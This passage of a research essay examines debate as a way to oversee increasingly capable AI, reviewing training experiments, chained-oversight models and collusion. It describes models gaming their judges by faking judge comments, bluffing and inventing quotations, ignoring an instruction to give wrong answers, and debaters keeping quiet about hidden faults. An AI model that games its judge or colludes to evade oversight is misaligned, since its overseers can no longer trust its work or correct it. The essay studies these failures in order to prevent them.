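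Overall accuracy would also be a poor measure of these judges. Suppose 10 out of every 100 proposed changes to a training recipe are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything lets through all ten faults but is still right 90% of the time, more often than the judges in Khan's experiment, who were right 88% of the time. A judge who is right 88% of the time about both sound and faulty changes lets through about one fault and rejects about 11 sound changes. A judge who is right 58% of the time lets through about four faults and rejects about 38 sound changes. A developer needs to know separately how often judges catch faulty changes and how often they reject sound ones. Most of these experiments don't report anything comparable.

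Researchers would have to test directly how well experts judge debates. They could start with work that people have already checked by hand, such as the write-ups in Epoch AI's test, in which the models are known to have hidden most of their reruns. One group of specialists would review each write-up without a debate, and another would read a debate about it. Both groups would have the same amount of time and the same records. The test would need many such cases, some faulty and some sound. Each group would have to give about 150 verdicts for the test to reliably distinguish 75% accuracy from 60%. At two hours per verdict, the two groups together would need about 600 hours.

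## Does training by debate work when an AI stands in for the human judge?

At five minutes each, human judges would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to judge every debate in a training run of 50,000. In a fast loop of recursive self-improvement, the successor model would be out of date before they finished. The work to be judged is also getting longer. A team at Google DeepMind points out in a blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

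The team therefore expects developers to let current models supply the rewards for training the next ones. People would write the rules of the debate, audit samples of the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. Before anyone can build a chain of such AI judges, a single judge has to remain reliable while debaters are trained on its verdicts. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for debate with AI judges, and training is a harder test because the debaters get thousands of chances to discover which bad arguments the judge accepts.

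### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model learns from rewards that another AI model assigns.

The debates were about competition mathematics. Alice, the generator, wrote a solution that ended in a final answer, and Bob, the critic, wrote a short critique of the solution. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. If she won six of the eight, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. This made the debate a constant-sum game, in which each side could gain only at the other's expense.

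Alice and Bob were the same model in two roles, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the run.

The math problems have known answers, which the researchers kept out of the debate training and used only to measure its results. For comparison, they also trained the model in two other ways. In one, the judge ruled on Alice's solution without a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly the best result that training could achieve.

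On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues place more importance on what happened after the peak. Without Bob, the judge's rewards kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

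The result comes from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they say this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### How they measured the judge's reliability

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an AI judge, as it is of a human one, because a judge that accepts every solution scores well when most solutions are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of correct verdict and both kinds of mistake. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

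Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems. If the judge accepts 70 of her correct solutions and 10 of her 25 wrong ones, its accuracy is 85% and its coefficient is 0.58. Now suppose Alice learns to make her mistakes more convincing, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops only to 77%, but the coefficient falls to 0.24.

In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice had no critic but stayed stable for much longer with debate. The transcripts show why. Without Bob, Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed,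 but she did not learn to fake comments.

Two simpler ways of helping the judge failed. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

The researchers also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. One explanation they suggest is that a trick often works on every problem, while mathematical knowledge helps only with some. If so, training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's behaviour on many others.

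### The critic hacks the judge too

In early runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of Bob's critiques. The critiques kept getting longer, and Bob won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. According to the blog post, Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs all limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. The researchers therefore regard judge hacking as the default outcome unless the developer restricts the debaters.

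Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might make. He also has a strong incentive to mislead. When 75% of Alice's solutions are correct, he can earn a reward on those only if the judge makes a mistake. In most runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything.

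In a separate test, the reward led Alice to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, just as it had led Bob to ignore an instruction to be honest. At first she complied, and sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she solved the problems normally, because correct solutions won more often. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a goal that a model has acquired in training.

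Even with the word limit, Bob wrote in bold and capital letters, demanded that the judge reject the solution, and quibbled over points such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The DeepMind team can tolerate some of this because, as in the original proposal, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. Bob doesn't need to be honest if his attacks make Alice's answers better. The blog post compares him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

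However, the limit restricts legitimate criticism. A critic can explain an arithmetic slip in 150 words, but may need far more to show that a flaw in the logging makes 300 experiments unreliable. The limit also deals with only one weakness of one judge. The researchers could confirm that it worked because they had an answer key, which AI research would often lack. Without one, a critic who won nearly every debate might be hacking the judge or finding real faults.

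Some of the difficulty lies with the judge. In another experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob against a fixed version of Alice. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too erratic for Bob to learn from.

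Human audits would catch some judge hacking. Anyone who read ten of Alice's late solutions from the runs without a critic would almost certainly have noticed her impersonating the judge. But if a trick appears in one debate in a thousand, auditors would have to read about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would still have to recognise it. Specialists could also judge a random sample of debates themselves to estimate the AI judge's reliability without an answer key, though this would miss any errors they share with the AI judge.

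### A weaker judge and an extra round

If each successor is much stronger than the last, the judge may fall further behind the debaters. To test this, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems itself.

The weakened judge was easier to hack. A critique from Bob helped it, and adding Alice's rebuttal helped it more. With both, Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved under the normal judge with a critique alone. In earlier tests, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

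The debates became worse to read. Bob bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw her reply, perhaps because a reply can show that a quotation is invented. Extra rounds may therefore make up for part of a judge's weakness. However, the researchers weakened the judge only by limiting how long it could think, which is different from using a judge that can't understand the subject.

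### Why other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, who trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited how long its model could reason. Easy problems also leave a critic with few real errors to find, which probably makes spurious objections the quickest way to win.

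A generator can improve while its judge gets worse because this kind of training depends on differences in reward between attempts. If a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average. The generator stops improving, or gets worse, only when some wrong solutions receive as much reward as correct ones.

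*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studied the judge's verdicts without training any models. It paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairs compared with consultancy, in which the AI chose its own answer and defended it without a critic. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics and found that debate improved the verdicts in five of eight pairs.

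Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pair where debate failed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was the critic and the smaller gpt-oss-20B was the judge. A review of this judge's correct verdicts found that it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic. With a critic, it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and worked through the problem only 16% to 31% of the time.

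The June update also shows a weakness in a successful pair. On programming problems, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges were mostly accepting what the critic said without checking it.

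In the experiment with untrained critics, the judge could reasonably trust the critic, because the critic was free to agree with the solution and wasn't rewarded for attacking a correct one. A judge that trusted the critic in the DeepMind experiment would have ruled for Bob in nearly every debate. A test with untrained critics can therefore show that a judge can use good criticism, but not whether it can avoid being misled by a critic that has learned to win.

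In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful argument from a sample of up to 20. Each question took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500, so they used only 28 questions in the main experiment.

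On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best made the generator win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the critic's best arguments instead of typical ones made almost no difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

This appears to contradict the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The most likely explanation is a difference in optimization pressure. Picking the best of a few solutions to each question favours tricks that the model already tries occasionally. Long training can make a trick such as impersonating the judge appear in almost every solution, and a fixed critic may not keep up. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges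 that its method can't detect tricks that spread across questions, and that a trained critic might show a benefit only under stronger pressure.

Experiments on rebuttals have also had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, and the DeepMind team found that rebuttals helped only with the weakened judge. A rebuttal adds little when the critic is mostly honest or the judge can spot a bad critique unaided, so it should help most when the critic is misleading and the judge can't tell.

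| Experiment | Training of the debaters | What the critic could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Full training | Attack, within a word limit | Accuracy held near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Full training | Attack | Accuracy rose but judge hacking got worse |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Agree or disagree | Better verdicts in five of eight pairs |
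| Arcadia Alignment | None, but selection of the best arguments | Attack | A critic helped, a better-optimised critic did not |

Older and smaller studies are only loosely consistent with these findings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that self-play raised an AI judge's accuracy by four percentage points on questions about stories. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training improves a model's own answers.

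Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a very small model to play prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's claims. The rewards followed the theory, but the players settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that lack of scale isn't the only cause, and that rewards which favour honesty in theory don't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and in the untrained comparison the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. A larger model might at least follow the rules, but a general problem would remain, because a debate may be able to certify an answer that no training process would teach a model to find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on scalable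 oversight should centre on this problem.

### Asking the models to agree instead

If critics learn to bluff, one option is to stop rewarding them for winning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models look for the exact point where they disagreed, discuss the evidence and change their answers if persuaded. A weaker judge then read the discussion and chose an answer. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to stick to its first answer.

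The test used 620 difficult questions from science and other expert subjects. On each question, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation, 57.0% after reading separate explanations from the two models, and 49.2% after debate, which is about the same as guessing between the two answers. Cooperation helped the weakest judges most. With stronger judges, debate did better by about three to four points.

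But the judges contributed almost nothing to the success of cooperation. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who always trusted the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judges were with cooperation. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to be honest, and warn that both may settle on the same wrong answer. They didn't train the models under either method.

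*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that a judge who believes whatever an AI says will be accurate as long as the AI is usually right. It proposes measuring how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood, where the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the AI's answer. If the judge gives an honest AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying AI's answer 0.6, the difference in scores is about 0.29. A judge who believes whatever the AI says gives both answers the same probability, so the difference is zero.

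By this standard, a judge who accepts any agreement gives two models no reason to agree on the truth. Debate did better than the other methods in a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, which used 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Cooperation may still be a good way to get answers from models that a developer already trusts. As a reward in training, it would have to work even when models learn to agree for the sake of the reward, which nobody has tested.

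### Debate also makes the model more capable

In the DeepMind experiment, training by debate raised the model's accuracy from slightly below 66% to 74.7% without showing it any correct answers. Most of this gain would have come without a critic, since training with the judge alone reached 72.6%, but debate increased the gain and kept accuracy from falling back.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on two-player zero-sum language games and found that their reasoning also improved on unrelated tasks. Training against a fixed opponent failed, whereas in self-play the opponent kept getting stronger. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) use discussion among copies of a model, with no separate judge, to improve the model without outside supervision.

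Training by debate can speed up the recursive self-improvement it is supposed to oversee. Developers can already train models easily on tasks with automatic checks, such as code that has to pass tests. They have much more trouble with tasks such as choosing an experiment or interpreting a result, which are among the tasks people still do in AI research. A debate that rewarded good research judgement would help to automate them. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Hosseini Mohtasham et al., 2026) is already a step in this direction. It uses a group of AI models as the judge, which rewards another model for its scientific ideas.

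The gain in capability helps because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their product. It could also reduce harm directly. According to the blog post, a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may come to cheat more generally, so more accurate rewards should make its successors better behaved. The experiment didn't measure this, and Kenton and colleagues list deception and scheming among the behaviours that future work should examine.

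In this design, Alice and Bob share one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so discarding Bob's critiques after training doesn't remove what the model learned while writing them. In the runs with the weakened judge, that included inventing quotations. Nobody knows whether this makes the model more likely to bluff elsewhere. Training Bob as a separate model would avoid the problem but take twice the memory.

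A frozen judge also falls further behind the debaters as training succeeds. The developer could replace it with the newly trained model, which would be better at mathematics and perhaps harder to fool. But that model was trained under the old judge, so it would carry over whatever the old judge had failed to catch.

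## Does the method hold over successive generations?

A developer can replace the judge with each newly trained model, so that people check the first model, the first judges debates between copies of the second, the second judges the third, and so on. Researchers call this nested oversight. The developer can instead keep the same human judges, but the gap in ability between them and the debaters widens with each generation. Nested oversight keeps each gap small but adds more steps, and a failure at any step can undermine all the later ones.

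### Where the human remains

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of models for AI safety research in which people directly check only the first. Agent 0 helps people gather evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), and Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2. The plan fails from the start if Agent 0 is scheming. It also fails if a model is honest but nobody can assess its work, so before Agent 1 helps check Agent 2, people need to know that they will still be able to assess Agent 1's research.

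In early generations, people choose the research questions and decide whether test results will carry over to real use. Later, the agents make more of these judgments, and people can't read most of the work. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at that stage to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

In a late generation, people can still check that the logs are complete, run formal proofs through a proof checker, and test the AI judge on questions with known answers. They can also rule on the last small step of a debate if they understand it, and they can refuse to promote a model. But they can't confirm that the fifth model judged the sixth correctly on a question no person can answer, so they have to trust every earlier round of judging.

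If human judges keep deciding which models to promote while the chain of AI judges handles training, they can also check each generation independently of the AI judges, though the gap in ability between humans and the models keeps widening.

### A model of the chain

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tries to calculate how likely such a chain is to succeed. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. In debate, the overseer is the judge and the stronger system plays the debaters.

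They rate players with the Elo system from chess. Let *J* be the overseer's rating at the game and *D* the overseen system's rating. The overseer's chance of winning, *p*, is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

With equal ratings, *p* is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability, *g*, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that skill at a game, *E*, depends on general ability in three stages.

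| General ability | Skill at the game | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *g* at or below *g*₁ | *E*₁ | The model is too weak to play properly |
| *g* between *g*₁ and *g*₂ | *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) | Each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill |
| *g* at or above *g*₂ | *E*₂ | The model plays as well as anyone can |

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the levels of general ability at which skill starts and stops rising, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the lowest and highest skill ratings, and α is the slope between them. Each role has its own curve, so a model may gain more skill as an overseer than as an opponent. All three stages appeared in a counting game where players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models often broke the rules, while the strongest played perfectly, so further ability did not improve their play.

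For a chain of *n* steps, Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *P* is the chance that the whole chain succeeds, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances at the individual steps.

Suppose the first judge has a general rating of 1,000 and the developer wants to oversee a model rated 1,400. Both slopes are 1, and a model with a general rating of 1,000 has a skill of 1,600 as a judge but only 1,000 as a debater. If the first judge oversees the target directly, *J* is 1,600 and *D* is 1,400, so *p* is 76%.

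With an intermediate model rated 1,200 added, the first judge has a 400-point skill advantage over that model and oversees it successfully 90.9% of the time. The intermediate model has a skill of 1,800 as a judge, so it also has a 400-point advantage over the target. The chain succeeds with probability 0.909 × 0.909, or 82.6%. The next table extends the example and compares it with an even game, in which a model is equally skilled in both roles.

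| Steps | Gap in general ability per step | Game favours the judge: one step | Game favours the judge: whole chain | Even game: one step | Even game: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 133 | 93.6% | 82.1% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 36.0% | 1.7% |

Arguments for nested oversight often rely on keeping the gap in ability between generations small. In this model, small gaps help only if the judge would have a clear advantage over equally able debaters. In an even game, the judge loses to an equally able debater half the time, so adding steps makes the chain worse. Even when the game favours the judge, adding steps eventually does more harm than good.

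### What the debates showed

For the debate game, Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four collections, which cover common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, stories and logic puzzles. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A judge without access to the source text then read the exchange and picked a side.

More capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at misleading a judge. This is encouraging and fits Khan and colleagues' finding that greater persuasiveness helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones. However, the stronger judges may already have known more of the answers, in which case the debates contributed less to their accuracy.

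The result was less favourable in a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another, the overseer, looked for it. General ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than it helped the overseer. Stronger models produced more working flaws, although each flaw was no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted curves to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed against a model 400 points above the first overseer. They estimated 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which were the code game, Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), and a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from its developer.

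In debate, the judge picks the right side 51.7% of the time, less than two percentage points better than a coin flip. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher figure is not a sign of safety.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that debate's success rate levels off near 50% as the gap grows. The researchers' web summary of the same name instead describes success in their games as falling to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. A 50% floor makes sense for a single verdict by a judge who guesses. Guessing gets three verdicts in a row right only 12.5% of the time, and a judge with predictable errors can do worse than guessing.

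These estimates also go beyond the data. The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no game involved a 400-point gap. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and every judge was an AI model. To apply the calculation to a chain that starts with people, researchers would have to measure human judges on the same scale.

Engels and colleagues recommend designing games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the opponent does. In debate, a developer could try to do this by giving the judge evidence that neither debater can fake. Such evidence seemed to make a large difference in the experiments with people.

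### How small failures add up

Oversight succeeds in a generation if no serious flaw gets through. If each generation has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a 99% chance per generation, it is about 90%.

| Success per generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
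| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

A generation may involve several decisions, so the judge's reliability on each one has to be higher than these figures. If a developer rules on five changes per generation and has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious flaw each time, the chance of avoiding one across the whole generation is about 95%.

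The risk over successive generations also depends on how often models have serious flaws. If one generation in ten has a serious flaw and the judge catches 88% of such flaws, the judge misses a flaw in 1.2% of generations. The chance of at least one miss in ten generations is then about 11%. Halving the share of flawed models would reduce this risk about as much as halving the share of flaws the judge misses, so the quality of training matters as much as the quality of the debates.

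Engels and colleagues also calculate a half-life, the time after which the chance that people are still in control has fallen to 50%. They assume that oversight takes place at regular intervals and that any failure is permanent. If *f* is the chance of failure each time and τ is the time between rounds, the half-life is

*t*½ = τ × log(½) / log(1 − *f*)

If each round has a 5% chance of failure, the half-life, or the number of rounds after which the chance of having avoided failure drops to 50%, is about 13.5 rounds. That is almost seven years with one round every six months, but just over a year with one every month. Faster recursive self-improvement would therefore increase the yearly risk of failure under the same judge. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the American standard for nuclear reactors, which limits core damage to less than one event in 10,000 years of operation.

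### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the success rates of successive generations assumes that their failures are independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. If each of ten generations has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% under independence. It falls to 50% if no chain of ten ever contains more than one failure, and rises to 95% if a shared blind spot makes all ten succeed or fail together.

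A shared blind spot makes recovery harder, although this calculation shows no harm from it. A later judge with different weaknesses might find a flaw that an earlier judge missed, and the developer could then return to an older model. If all the judges share the weakness that hid the flaw, none of them will find it. Differences between judges can matter a great deal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three different AI monitors did 2.4 times better than three copies of one monitor with equal computing power. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers can count on recovery at all, because a misaligned model could do serious damage before anyone finds the mistake.

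Models in a chain are likely to share weaknesses because each helps to train or evaluate the next. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. If an agent invents a faulty measure of safety, the fault also spreads to all later research that tries to improve scores on it. The method's chance of success may therefore fall with each generation. If it starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point per generation, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 37%, compared with 60% if it stays at 95%.

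Errors can also be linked within a generation. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten will be misleading only once in ten billion cases. But if the papers all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, all ten could be misleading 10% of the time. Separate debates about each paper might reveal nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine evidence linked in this way.

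One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much information the studies preserved. People would have less to read and fewer links between results to consider, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a safety decision.

The deception in the experiments by Engels and colleagues was also artificial, because they prompted models to deceive. A model with a hidden goal might behave honestly in tests and save its deception for a decision that matters. Training can bring out tricks that a prompt does not, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiment with a frozen judge. The measured success rates may therefore be too high.

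Finally, generations may not be evenly spaced. In the worked example that favours the judge, one step succeeds 91% of the time across a 200-point gap and 76% across a 400-point gap, but only 24% across an 800-point gap. A breakthrough in training could produce a jump that large before the developer has a suitable judge. The developer might be able to train models of intermediate strength as extra links, but it would have to hold back the strongest model until they were ready.

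### Critiques of critiques

A developer could also add layers of review within a generation. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether the task gets easier with each further layer.

In Wen and colleagues' procedure, people first answer a question and explain their reasoning. Someone else then compares two answers, writes a critique and gives their own answer. The next person compares two critiques in the same way, and further layers repeat the process. The researchers tested this with 32 university graduates, most of whom labelled data for a living. On 64 school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% with one more layer.

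Much of this improvement may come from the extra work. The researchers estimate that the last layer takes about as much work as seven separate answers. A majority vote among seven answers was right 86% of the time, so the layers added about eight percentage points more than the vote did, or five questions out of 64. On an English exam, the layers scored 67% and the vote scored 57%.

Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques from a small and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 AI model, on questions where the models did better than the people.

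| Questions and model | People alone | AI alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

People did better with the AI's help than they or the AI had done alone, which supports the idea that a weaker judge can improve a stronger system's work. However, accuracy fell slightly at the last layer in all three cases. The drops are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that a developer can keep adding layers as models improve.

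In tests without people, extra layers generally helped when a weaker model supervised a stronger one. A stronger supervisor did better by judging the answers directly, perhaps because the weaker model's critiques of its own work were misleading. The first result is the relevant one for a human judging a more capable successor.

Layers of critique also lack debate's main protection against dishonesty. The model under review criticised its own answers, and no opponent was rewarded for exposing a bad critique. A model could hide a flaw by leaving it out of every layer, much as two debaters could by cooperating.

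Several people who rely on the same critique may make the same mistake. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper based on one AI-written critique, giving it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may mean only that all four followed the critique, in which case their ratings provide little more evidence than a single rating would.

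A weaker model could advise its successor during training instead of judging it. Advising is less demanding because the critic only has to suggest a useful change. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weak models improved stronger models' results on tests of reasoning and alignment, though reliable improvement depended on their quality. The developer would still need a judge to decide whether the improved successor is safe to promote.

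## Would the debaters stay opponents?

A human judge needs Bob to expose the faults he finds. If the debaters worked together, Alice could propose a change with a hidden fault, and Bob could keep quiet about it while raising a few harmless objections. The judge would see what looked like a real debate and reach the wrong verdict. Researchers call this collusion. It differs from an obfuscated argument, in which Bob can't find the fault.

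### What the debaters could gain by cooperating

The zero-sum reward is the main protection against collusion. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the rewards add up to 1 whatever the debaters agree to, so Alice has nothing to offer Bob in that debate for his silence. She could promise to let him win the next one, but he would be giving up a certain win for one she might not deliver.

This works only if the debaters care about nothing except the reward. Suppose Bob also wants the faulty change to go into the successor, perhaps because it would make the successor harder for people to control. Let *v* be how much he values this, measured in debate wins. If *v* is more than 1, he will lose on purpose, even without a deal with Alice or a message from her.

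Collusion is more complicated when either debater could expose it. Suppose Alice and Bob defend rival versions of a training recipe with the same hidden fault, which both debaters want to keep. If neither mentions the fault, each has an even chance of winning and the fault goes into the successor, but if either reveals it, the developer rejects both versions.

| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob reveals the fault |
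|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | Each gets ½ + *v* | Alice gets 0, Bob gets 1 |
| Alice reveals the fault | Alice gets 1, Bob gets 0 | Each gets ½ |

When *v* is below ½, each debater does better by revealing the fault, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *v* is above ½, a debater does better by keeping quiet if the other is likely enough to do the same. The probability must be greater than 1/(2*v*), which is 50% for *v* = 1 and 5% for *v* = 10.

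So a debater that cares mainly about its reward will usually expose the fault, while one that cares much more about what happens after the debate may keep quiet even if it expects the other debater to reveal it. Which kind would training produce? Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the basic story of instrumental convergence seems right to him. On this view, systems with very different goals will all seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Irving also sees no strong reason to expect a model that cheats in small ways to behave well once it could carry out a large and harmful plan. If he is right, *v* could be high even for debaters that have no loyalty to each other.

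### Copies that can predict each other

In self-play, Alice and Bob are copies of one model. Two exact copies in the same situation would make the same choice, so either both would reveal the fault or both would keep quiet. A copy that realised this might keep quiet even in a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better if neither reveals the fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects superintelligent systems to manage this kind of cooperation.

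In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the programmer George Hotz argues that AI systems would not cooperate with each other. Each one's best plan is to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it, so both end up betraying. Hotz thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree because they differ on whether AI systems will look like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices", and he expects them to stay inscrutable more or less permanently. That would make cooperation harder, because an AI that can't read another's weights can't check whether the other will keep a promise.

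His objection is weakest for debaters that share their weights. Bob doesn't have to read Alice's weights if he can treat his own inclinations as evidence of hers. When *v* is well above ½, a reasonably good guess about her inclinations is enough.

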